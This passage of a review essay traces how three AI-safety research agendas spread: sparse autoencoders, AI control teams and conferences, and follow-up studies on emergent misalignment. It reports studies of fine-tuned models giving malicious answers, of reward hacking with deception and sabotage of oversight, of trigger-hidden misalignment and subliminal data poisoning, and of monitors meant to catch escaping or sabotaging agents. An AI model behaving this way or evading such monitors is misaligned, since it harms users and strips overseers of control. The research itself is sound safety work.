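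SAEs did help in one way. With them, the team noticed that a question mark was a strong sign of a harmless prompt in the original data, because all the harmful examples were instructions. They fixed this before running the comparison, and the fix also improved the linear probe. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this slightly favours the probe.

One failed task would not have changed the team's plans, but several parallel projects had also gone badly, including attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from a model and to steer its behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that simple baselines matched SAEs across a range of probing tasks. This is only partly independent evidence, because two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also wrote the DeepMind post. But the group had hoped SAEs would prove useful.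 *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how they repeatedly found promising results for SAEs, then saw the advantage disappear once they had built a strong baseline.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that SAE quality scores are broadly similar for trained language models and models with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score can't by itself show that an SAE has found what a trained model learned.

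The DeepMind researchers decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research for the moment and keep SAEs as one tool among others. They speculated that the interpretability community had somewhat over-invested in the method, but they did not tell everyone to stop working on it. They thought future work should spend less time improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity and more time understanding why SAEs fall short.

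### The case for keeping SAEs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the DeepMind team had chosen a poor test. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. The experiment tested whether a classifier does better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that it would. Another commenter added that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept when clean labelled examples are available, so an SAE starts at a disadvantage.

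This is a good objection to the comparison with sparse probes, but it is weaker against another DeepMind result. The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of features. On familiar prompts, those probes did almost as well as the probe on the original activations, but on unfamiliar ones they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the SAE had been trained on chat data. The SAE had lost some of the information about harmful intent, which is a modest failure of the SAE itself.

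A DeepMind researcher replied to Marks that the change of mind rested on all the evidence together. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. But he thought most of their interesting applications were in discovery, where the researcher doesn't know in advance what to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, June 2025) made this use its main recommendation. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts that nobody had to name beforehand, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept.

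Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unanticipated problems. He was more interested in cases where the problem is known but nobody has data that isolates it. His example was a classifier that relies on gender when guessing people's occupations from short biographies. A researcher can use an SAE to find the features that respond to gender and switch them off, without any examples labelled by gender.

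Simpler methods have repeatedly proved competitive with SAEs, which weakens both arguments. Deleting gendered words worked well on the biographies. Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in a dataset without an SAE. In an Anthropic exercise where teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, semantic search of the training data was a good alternative to SAEs. Marks accepted these results but argued that some of them count against interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular, which gives researchers little reason to join the SAE agenda.

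Later evidence is also mostly unfavourable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark in which researchers edit a model's activations to make it answer in a chosen language. A simple edit to the original activations scored 84.5, and the equivalent edit through an SAE scored 42.3. The edits were at different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

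*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the ICML conference in 2026, uses the kind of artificial data that Conjecture had used. Three of the four SAE designs it covers recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The interim report had found nearly full recovery. Both results can be right, because recovery depends heavily on how the artificial data are made and the SAE is set up. In another experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active features rose from 20 to 50. Nobody knows the right setting or the true features for a real language model.

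### How quickly people left

DeepMind's team moved away from SAEs about as quickly as it had taken them up. Its first SAE paper appeared six months after Anthropic's, and the team deprioritised the work eleven months later, only seven months after *Gemma Scope*. That is fast for a team that had built its tools around the method and whose members wrote that they had invested a lot of energy in it.

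The researchers mostly stayed in interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) covers work that applies simple tools such as probes to concrete safety problems, and estimates that this work occupies 30 to 60 full-time equivalents. Six of the eight people who reported the negative results also co-wrote the first output it lists, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A team with general skills can change its agenda without anyone changing jobs, which helps explain the speed of both the entry into sparse autoencoders and the partial retreat.

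Paper counts show no such retreat. Lamsiyah and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, a collection of language-technology papers. Their search centred on sparse autoencoders, dictionary learning, mechanistic interpretability, language models, feature circuits and activation steering. They found 194 distinct candidate papers and included 138. The table's "other uses and analyses" row combines four of their eight topics: linguistic structure, text analysis, knowledge and retrieval, and circuits and reasoning.

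| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 12 October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of SAEs | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying features | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Speech, images and video | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Other uses and analyses | 0 | 7 | 21 | 20 |
| **All studies** | **1** | **18** | **53** | **66** |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a growth curve. Their search concentrated on 2024 to 2026 and on papers about language. They also date each study by the version they cite, which moves many papers into a later year. For example, they count Cunningham and colleagues' paper as 2024 and OpenAI's June 2024 paper as 2025. Some of the papers in the 2026 column must have been finished before DeepMind's announcement.

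Delay can't explain all of it, however. The survey cites SAE preprints from August and September 2026, about a year and a half after the negative results. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (January 2026) still addresses the basic question in its title, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (March 2026) uses SAEs to explore a model's concepts. OpenAI had also used SAE features in its 2025 work on emergent misalignment. Anthropic's 2025 "circuit tracing" papers rely on transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. Smith and colleagues had been pessimistic about transcoders as well, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew different conclusions from much the same evidence.

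The mix of topics did change. Ten of the thirteen extra studies in 2026 are about speech, images and video, which suggests that much of the recent growth came from people outside AI safety. Work on SAE design fell from 28% of the studies in 2024 to 15% in 2026. Smith and colleagues thought the field should do less of this kind of work, but its share would probably have fallen anyway as the method matured.

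The retreat was narrow, at least in public. One leading team changed course within weeks or months of seeing the evidence, while the wider literature kept growing. This is partly because researchers who join an agenda eventually publish on it, while those who quit usually just stop appearing in the literature. DeepMind's post is unusual in announcing a change of course. Momentum also contributes, since a doctoral student who chose SAEs in the autumn of 2024, just after three major companies had endorsed them, could easily still be publishing on them in 2026.

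## AI control: from one nonprofit to teams in government and the labs

AI control depends more on large institutions than sparse autoencoder research does. Anyone with an open model and some computing power can train a sparse autoencoder, but a safeguard against a misbehaving AI has no effect until the company running that AI installs it. Redwood Research published its paper on AI control in December 2023, and the earliest public evidence of a dedicated control team elsewhere dates from about 14 months later. Most of the evidence for how institutions took up the agenda comes from job notices, conference pages and strategy posts.

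### The first teams

The paper received an oral presentation at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, in July 2024, seven months after it came out. Redwood Research's page on the agenda, *AI Control*, mentions the presentation. An oral presentation brings a paper to other researchers' attention, but it doesn't itself add staff to the topic.

Redwood had also made its case to companies and policymakers in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, arguing that developers could start at once because they can test whether a model is able to defeat a safeguard far more easily than whether it has good aims. Researchers at Anthropic published a paper that built on Redwood's work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood was citing it by early 2025, so the first paper from a large company took about 13 months at most.

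The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have had the first dedicated control team outside Redwood. By February 2025, AISI was advertising in a job notice, *Control Team*, for a lead research scientist for an initial group of three or four scientists. A second group, the "Control empirics team", would build realistic test settings for them. Some of this work must have started before the notice, because the first entry in AISI's list of control posts is a paper from 11 April 2025, too soon for anyone hired through the notice to have done much of the work on it.

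Also in February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team advertised for staff and said it planned to work a lot on monitoring, which it saw as a near-term example of control. This was a change of plan for an existing team. Rohin Shah, who leads it, said members mostly choose their own projects if they can convince him and find enough collaborators. Work on control in such a team can grow for months before it has a name or a budget.

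Anthropic's control team has the least certain start date because it had no clear public launch. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London*, a job notice that was online by early May 2025, lists control as the only research area for which Anthropic was hiring in its London office. The team is probably older than the notice, but the notice doesn't show how much older.

### Two conferences

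The organisers of ControlConf, the agenda's own conference, have published two dates for the first one. *Announcing ControlConf 2026* gives February 2025. *London ControlConf 2025* (2025), the event page of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that co-hosted the conference, gives 27–28 March 2025, as does FAR.AI's report of the same title, published on 4 May 2025. March is the better date because FAR.AI wrote the report within weeks of the event. The lag to the first conference is therefore 15 months.

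Redwood and AISI were the other two hosts. FAR.AI's event page lists 19 sessions, with two speakers from Anthropic, two from Google DeepMind and none from OpenAI. Three others came from Pivotal Research and MARS, which train newer researchers. The list is a loose guide to who was working on control, since it also includes talks on one nonprofit's research practices and a security company's product. FAR.AI wrote that many attendees were new to the field or had yet to engage with it directly.

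Redwood and FAR.AI held the second ControlConf in Berkeley on 18–19 April 2026, about 28 months after the founding paper. It had 200 attendees, but FAR.AI gives no attendance figure for London, so it is unclear whether attendance grew. The programme had changed, with OpenAI and Anthropic staff describing control measures their companies were already using and two speakers from METR covering how outsiders could test such measures.

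FAR.AI's account of the event, *ControlConf 2026* (11 May 2026), also describes how the field had changed in a year. Control had been "mostly a research conversation", with scattered papers, a few blog posts and dedicated teams at AISI and Anthropic. By spring 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring its internal coding agents, and Anthropic's coding tool had a mode in which a model decides whether to allow each action. Anthropic and Meta had published tests of whether their models could carry out sabotage unnoticed. David Rein of METR had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, with substantial access to its staff and systems.

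The hosts are describing their own field, which Redwood founded, so they have an obvious interest in showing that it has matured. The specific examples are more persuasive than the general claim, but FAR.AI calls the companies' systems only "control-like". A permission system that saves users from approving every command may be useful even if it couldn't stop a model that was trying to get around it. Rein's exercise also covered only some of one company's systems.

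AISI's own notices suggest less progress. *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes the control measures at leading developers as minimal, though arguably sufficient for the models of the time. *Control Red Team*, a recruitment notice with a deadline of 30 September 2026, says such measures are already critical to safety, but that their ability to catch a capable model attempting harm "remains largely untested". AISI was recruiting people to do that testing, so it had a reason to stress how much was left to do. But by then it had privileged access to several companies' measures, and few outsiders were better placed to judge them.

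### Control becomes part of the organisation chart

Google DeepMind took longer to create jobs with "control" in the title. It posted *Research Engineer/Scientist, AI Control*, a role in its Security & Privacy Research Team, on 24 November 2025. An April 2026 notice, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind*, was for a different group, within the safety team that Shah leads. One could reasonably count one or two control teams at the company, or none before 2026.

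Google DeepMind (2026) published its *AI Control Roadmap* on 18 June 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that the company assumes, for planning purposes, that a powerful agent might be misaligned and actively try to evade oversight. Redwood had started from the same assumption 30 months earlier. When the roadmap came out, a prototype monitoring system had already reviewed a million tasks done by coding agents inside Google DeepMind.

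By spring 2026 AISI had reorganised its work, and control was one of three sub-teams in its Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. *Sub Team Lead*, a notice from that spring, describes a group that works with companies to test their control measures, whereas the 2025 team had mainly set out to advance the research. The notice with the September deadline puts the whole Red Team at about a dozen people and still describes joining the control group as a chance to get in early. Nearly three years after the founding paper, the control team at the best-funded government institute in the field probably had no more than a handful of people.

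The table counts calendar months from December 2023. For undated notices it gives the latest possible date.

| Step | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Oral at ICML | July 2024 | 7 |
| AISI advertises for a control team lead | by February 2025 | 14 or less |
| Google DeepMind announces a turn to monitoring | February 2025 | 14 |
| First ControlConf, London | 27–28 March 2025 | 15 |
| Anthropic advertises for control in London | by early May 2025 | 17 or less |
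| Google DeepMind advertises an "AI Control" role | 24 November 2025 | 23 |
| Second ControlConf, Berkeley | 18–19 April 2026 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind publishes its *AI Control Roadmap* | 18 June 2026 | 30 |

### Why teams took longer than papers

Google DeepMind's first paper on sparse autoencoders came six months after Anthropic's. Building a control team takes longer, partly because it requires hiring. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said people were by far its biggest bottleneck and that it did not expect to run another public hiring round that year. An engineer who became convinced by control at the London conference in March would have missed the main opening by a month. Shah also warned that if a team grows by more than about a quarter in a short time, adding another person can do more harm than good. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) said it took a couple of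 months or more to get from application to offer, even though they were trying to shorten the process.

Government hiring has further obstacles. AISI's hiring process can have six stages, and successful candidates need security clearance. The institute offered its control lead at most £145,000 in 2026, about $195,000 at $1.35 to the pound. Google DeepMind offered an engineer on its Loss of Control team $174,000 to $252,000 before bonus and shares.

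Access is another difficulty, because control matters most inside the AI companies, where agents may work on sensitive code and outsiders can't normally see the systems. AISI's control team responded by building imitations of the companies' code and infrastructure, which it released as a software library in October 2025. Imitations are enough for a paper, but researchers need a company's cooperation to find out whether a real safeguard works. Such arrangements came late. Google DeepMind (2025) didn't announce its agreement to share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI until December 2025.

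The company then has to put control methods into use. At the London conference, Fabien Roger of Anthropic discussed cost and security as hurdles to using control in production. Nanda (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control*, said that control systems are difficult to introduce inside AI companies and that winning colleagues' support requires showing practical benefits. Shah thought outsiders exaggerated the bureaucracy at Google DeepMind, but agreed that it adds delay and that not every stakeholder takes the most severe risks seriously. A safety researcher can write a paper without persuading any of these people. In Berkeley, the opening talk raised the possibility that the field already has enough techniques and is limited by how much capability companies will give up for safety.

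Some of the delay may have been sensible. Control is meant for capable agents that act on their own, and companies had few of those in early 2024. The organisers of the second conference wrote that agents had improved greatly since the first, and that control was only now nearing the point where the safety of real deployments depends on it. Farquhar and Shah expected control measures to become "load-bearing for safety in the near future", which implies that they weren't yet in July 2026. If so, a company that had built a full control team in 2024 would have been early, and the 14 months partly reflect how long the problem took to become pressing.

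### Should the field have staffed control at all?

The best-known objection came in January 2025, just before most of this hiring. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that control addresses only a small part of the risk. He described control research as dealing only with scheming (deliberate deception by a model with its own aims), and only in the first AI systems powerful enough to transform research or the economy. He expected most of the danger to come later, from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

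The early systems matter in his account because companies will use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe. He thought the most likely failure was "slop", work that looks right at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely test a solution by building a superintelligence, so the company mistakes slop for a solution, goes ahead and loses control. No model schemes in this scenario, so safeguards against scheming would not help.

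Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limits but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He said that stopping early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research seemed robustly good, and that sceptics should have to explain why the field could ignore the problem. He also counted getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, though he acknowledged that researchers had mostly studied preventing catastrophes because that was simpler. He had not published a detailed estimate of control's importance, partly because it would require forecasting how powerful AI will develop.

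A simple calculation shows where the two positions diverge. Let p be the chance of catastrophe from scheming by early systems and q the chance of a later catastrophe from superintelligence. The chance of avoiding both is (1 − p)(1 − q). Cutting p by one percentage point raises that chance by (1 − q) points, and cutting q by one point raises it by (1 − p) points. Wentworth finds estimates of 2 to 20% for p sensible, so this example uses 10%. Cutting q by one point then helps nine times as much as cutting p by one point if q is 90%, but only about 1.3 times as much if q is 30%.

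So the objection is strong for people who are very pessimistic about superintelligence and fairly weak for others. Even with q at 90%, control would still be the better use of effort if the same work could take either ten points off p or one point off q. Control also lowers q if it produces trustworthy research from models that would otherwise sabotage their work. One reader objected that the same techniques would speed up the development of superintelligence. Shlegeris answered that this applies to almost anything that gives developers more options at that stage.

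About eight months later, Wentworth returned to the thread and wrote that Shlegeris had not really answered the core of his critique, and that he himself had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's central claim. They disagreed about whether scheming in early systems is likely and hard to fix, but had never debated it.

The agenda has since moved some way towards the objection. Alex Mallen of Redwood spoke in Berkeley about models that mostly aim to score well on their current task, and FAR.AI lists sloppy work on hard-to-check tasks as one danger of such models. The institutions that hired for control also accept part of Wentworth's premise. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from early 2025, AISI warned that control does not reliably scale past a certain level of capability and announced that it was hiring for an alignment team alongside the control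 team. Farquhar and Shah know of no approach other than alignment that might scale. Shah described control to Fortune as a way to limit the harm if alignment fails (*Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, 2026).

It is hard to tell whether control took people away from harder problems. The 2025 shallow review gives a range of 5 to 50 full-time equivalents for control, which is at most 8% of the roughly 600 technical researchers in McAleese's count and well below Shlegeris's 20%. Some of the new people would probably not have worked on superintelligence otherwise, since the conferences invited information security professionals and one of Google DeepMind's control roles was in a security team. But control clearly competes with alignment on Shah's team, whose members can choose between the two. Farquhar and Shah expected a growing share of the team's effort to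 go into putting its research into practice, including control.

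## The follow-up papers on emergent misalignment

Anyone able to fine-tune a model could repeat the founding emergent misalignment experiment of February 2025, so research didn't have to wait for a company or a government to build a team. By the end of July, about a dozen follow-ups were public. Researchers spent most of that interval responding to the result, unlike the few weeks between the first two papers on SAEs in language models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that the experts the founding team surveyed before publishing did not expect the result, which suggests that few people were already working on it.

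### The founding experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues made the discovery reported in *Emergent Misalignment* by accident. In their slides for a 2025 conference talk, they trace it to an earlier project on whether models are aware of behaviour they have learned. They asked a copy of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, and it answered "No".

The training set consisted of 6,000 coding requests, each paired with insecure code and no comment or explanation. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the system change the copy. The team filtered out anything that mentioned security, and the words "kill" and "exploit" appear nowhere in the data. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

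The main test used eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar judge removed incoherent answers. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature, reports an average of 20% misaligned answers for the fine-tuned model and 0% for the original. In one example, the fine-tuned model suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman.

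The team also trained three kinds of comparison model:

- Secure-code models had very similar training, but on code without the flaws.
- Educational models had the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class.
- Jailbroken models had training to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them.

None of the control models showed similar misalignment. The educational models are the most informative, because they were trained on the same code as the insecure-code models and only the request was different. Betley and colleagues concluded that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code as well as to the code itself. The comparison with the jailbroken models distinguishes the effect from ordinary misuse. Jailbroken models comply with harmful requests, whereas the insecure-code models usually refuse them but give malicious answers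 to harmless ones.

Betley and colleagues wrote in their abstract that what drives emergent misalignment, how to predict it, and how to prevent it were still open questions. Readers soon also asked whether it happens outside insecure code and a few models. The team published a separate post, *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, where one commenter listed experiments they would consider running if nobody else had.

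### Fifteen follow-ups by August

The team behind the original emergent misalignment paper lists follow-up work on its website. A version of the list that runs to August 2025 has 15 items, three of them by the same team.

| Month in 2025 | New items | Running total | Months since the founding paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| April | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| May | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| June | 6 | 7 | 4 |
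| July | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| August | 3 | 15 | 6 |

The first outside follow-up appeared two months after the original paper if outsiders wrote the April item, and four months after it if they did not. The first paper from a large company also took four months. OpenAI published its study on 18 June, and *Model Organisms*, which had two Google DeepMind co-authors, appeared slightly earlier that month. The tenth follow-up came in July, after five months, or by August, not counting the original group's own three papers.

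This version of the list contains nothing from the autumn of 2025 or later. It may also miss small projects, which are easy to overlook, and failed attempts, which people seldom write up. One reader of *Model Organisms* mentioned that amateurs had put supposedly misaligned models online that did not seem to work, and nobody has counted those attempts. Arb Research's 2025 review, which covers the year to November, lists about 14 plausible follow-ups, fewer than the website had by August. Either at least one of the two lists is incomplete, or they differ on what counts as a follow-up.

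It is also hard to say who counts as an outsider, because most people in a field this small have some connection to the founders of a popular idea. Mia Taylor generated the medical data for *Model Organisms* and co-wrote two other follow-ups with members of the founding team. Owain Evans, who supervised the founding work, co-wrote a July paper on "persona vectors" with researchers from outside the team.

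In the *Peer Review File*, which contains the Nature referees' reports and the replies to them, the team counted 72 citations a little over seven months after the preprint. The fifteen follow-ups are about a fifth of that number.

### Other data and other models

The obvious worry was that the effect might be specific to one dataset. Turner and colleagues also wanted a better dataset for a practical reason. The clearest open-weight example in the founding paper, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. This would have made it hard for anyone studying the model's internals to distinguish misalignment from incoherence.

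"Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment" used three datasets of harmful advice, on medicine, extreme sports and risky investments, which GPT-4o wrote in reply to innocent questions. A standard Qwen chat model fine-tuned on this advice gave misaligned answers 18 to 39% of the time, and under 1% of its answers were incoherent. All nine models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned to some degree with every dataset. Google's Gemma models were the most resistant, and one of them needed three passes through the data to reach 10% misaligned answers.

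The researchers also checked that the models weren't just repeating bad advice about their training topic. For the model trained on extreme sports, 90% of the misaligned answers were not about sport. The evidence is weaker for the financial data, because another researcher later found that smaller models' answers often returned to finance.

Chua and colleagues reported similar results in *Thought Crime*, also from June 2025, using subtly harmful advice on medicine, law and security. They extended the work to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought, and fine-tuned them with the reasoning switched off. The rates below come from the founding team's reply to the referees and from Turner and colleagues.

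| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | Medical, legal and security advice | 48%, 40% and 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | 6% |
| Qwen-32B (chat model) | Medical, sports and financial advice | 18–39% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | Medical, legal and security advice | 18%, 5% and 14% |

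OpenAI's study covered the widest range of settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including car maintenance, mathematics and career advice, and wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned in every domain, and the subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than the obvious ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the normal one, which is evidence against the idea that the fine-tuning merely undoes safety training.

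Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in a narrow domain made it misaligned elsewhere. This is surprising because a score carries far less information than the thousands of written examples used in fine-tuning, which could carry traces of whatever produced them. They took the result as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

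No company would use any of these datasets on purpose, and one Nature referee doubted that the effect mattered in practice. Reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, is a more realistic source because it can arise in ordinary training. The evidence from 2025 was mixed. OpenAI researchers trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks and saw more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. In August, *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues, reported broader misalignment in models trained to cheat on harmless tasks. In November, nine months after the founding paper, Anthropic published its own work on misalignment from reward hacking.

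The evidence for emergent misalignment is also weaker when the training data is human-written. When OpenAI fine-tuned models on wrong answers written by people, the models became broadly misaligned only if they were also slightly incoherent afterward or had already been slightly misaligned before fine-tuning. Nearly all the demonstrations without either problem used training data written by another language model.

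### Why a narrow task has broad effects

The leading explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens an unpleasant one. Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on GPT-4o's activations. They ran the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much more active each had become. They then tested each of the top 1,000 by changing the activations x to x + sd, where d is the feature's direction and s sets the strength. They looked for features where a positive s made the normal model misaligned and a negative s made the misaligned model behave better.

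Ten features stood out. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. Some of the o3-mini models mentioned such characters in their reasoning, including a "bad boy persona" and "AntiGPT". This is good evidence that the feature has a causal role, though steering is imprecise. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) acknowledges that steered answers are sometimes incoherent or break off abruptly.

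Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. They kept the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed and trained a "rank-1 adapter" at one of its 48 layers. That part of the network normally turns an input x into Wx. With the adapter, it gives Wx + (a·x)b, where a and b are lists of numbers learned in training. The size of the added term depends on the text, but its direction is always that of b. Even with this small change, the model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time when trained on the sports data, 16% on the medical data and 21.5% on the financial data.

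A companion paper published the same month, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, identified a direction for misalignment in the model's activations. Removing this direction eliminated much of the bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, adds that different fine-tuned models converge on the same representation. A model can learn to give bad medical advice without behaving badly in other ways, but the paper suggests that misalignment spreads because becoming generally bad is a more stable and efficient solution to the same training problem.

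In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule, looking for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without causing broad misalignment. They found no strong example. They did find that the model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, which is some progress on the founding paper's question about prediction.

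A referee asked in 2025 whether the original training text could explain the effect, and the founding team left the question for future work. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues addressed it in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning, found features that cause misalignment and traced those features to one million web documents. There they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models.

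Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened features connected with safety and with the model's identity as an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar result. Switching some of the weakened features back on made misaligned models behave better, but suppressing many of the most effective ones in a normal model did little to make it worse. These results suggest that misalignment involves both gaining a bad persona and losing a good one, and that the two are partly separate.

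### Undoing it

Reversing the effect turned out to be easy, at least when a developer knows it is there. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on secure code. Misalignment fell to 0% after 30 steps of the secure-code training, or 120 examples, though a table in their paper gives 200 examples for full suppression. The insecure-code training had used 6,000. The corrective data could also come from an unrelated subject. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (2025), a one-week student project at the ARENA training course, participants returned misaligned models to their original levels of alignment with questions and answers expressing optimism about the future of AI.

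Diluting the bad data also helps, though how much depends on the subject. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of a mixed dataset, but for harmful medical advice, 25% was enough.

Stopping training early doesn't prevent emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues checked a Qwen model every ten steps and found that misalignment had started to separate from the secure-code baseline by about step 40, while the model was still improving at the coding task. Adding a penalty for broad change looks more promising. The literature review in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues that avoids broad misalignment by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

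Preventing misalignment by filtering training data is harder. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a later version of *Subliminal Learning*, describes an experiment in which researchers misaligned a "teacher" model using the insecure-code data, then had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes a case in which researchers trained a model on the kindly goals of the Terminator in the second film, data that a filter would have no reason to remove. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the Terminator's murderous goals from that film.

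Both results also make the re-alignment figures less reassuring. The original paper had already shown that a model's misalignment can stay hidden until a trigger word appears in the prompt, so a score of 0% on ordinary questions can't rule out misalignment.

### How much the rate depends on the question

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team selected. The team also tested GPT-4o on 48 questions fixed in advance. A commenter on *Model Organisms* gave the rate on those 48 questions as 5.7%, almost the same as the jailbroken model's 5.2%, and criticised the founding paper for hand-picking its test questions. The average over all 56 questions, weighted equally, is about 8%. One of the Nature referees made a related complaint that every model except GPT-4o had a rate of around 3% or less on the 48 questions.

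The commenter thought *Model Organisms* had made matters worse. In his view, it had failed to reproduce a strong effect from code, then got higher rates of misalignment by making the training more like the test, with both now in plain English and about giving advice. He saw this as evidence that misalignment transfers only weakly from one kind of task to another.

Turner and colleagues replied that the dispute was about what "broad" means. They thought recommending murder was very different from recommending the wrong vitamin, even if both are advice. For anyone who disagreed, they pointed to OpenAI's reward-hacking experiment as a possibly better example. They did not answer the point about the jailbroken model, which is the more damaging one because the founding paper relied on that comparison to show that its finding was new.

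In a fuller defence to the referees, the founding team reported that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates of misalignment than GPT-4o on the 48 questions. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, produced no clear pattern, and misalignment persisted at lower settings. The insecure-code models also did worse than the comparison models on two large outside tests, one of honesty and one of ethical decisions. The team's main argument was that the exact rate mattered little, because a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so a few percent of the time.

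A study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI gives the founding paper some independent support. They used 44 of its questions and a stricter grader that did not count merely wanting more power as misalignment, and they still found the effect. If all 44 questions came from the original 56, at least 36 were outside the selected eight. The researchers also suggested why training on code gave lower rates of misalignment than training on advice. Models trained on code tend to answer with code, which the grader does not count as misaligned, so part of the gap the commenter noticed may come from the measurement.

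The criticism of the headline number still holds. When Betley and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer in the form of Python code, its misalignment rate rose, and some models that had seemed unaffected became misaligned. The largest change was in a base model, which lacks the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 5.6% of the time when the prompt labelled its side of the conversation "User_2" and 58.2% of the time when the label was "Assistant". Comparable models trained on secure code stayed below 3% with either label. A figure such as 20% therefore applies to a particular combination of model, questions and format, and is weak evidence of how often a deployed model would misbehave.

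### Whether it needed a new name

Some of the debate was about whether "emergent misalignment" is a distinct phenomenon. The commenter on *Model Organisms* joked that the paper had also discovered "emergent sportiness". He argued that models generalise every concept they learn, and that researchers single out misalignment only because they care about it.

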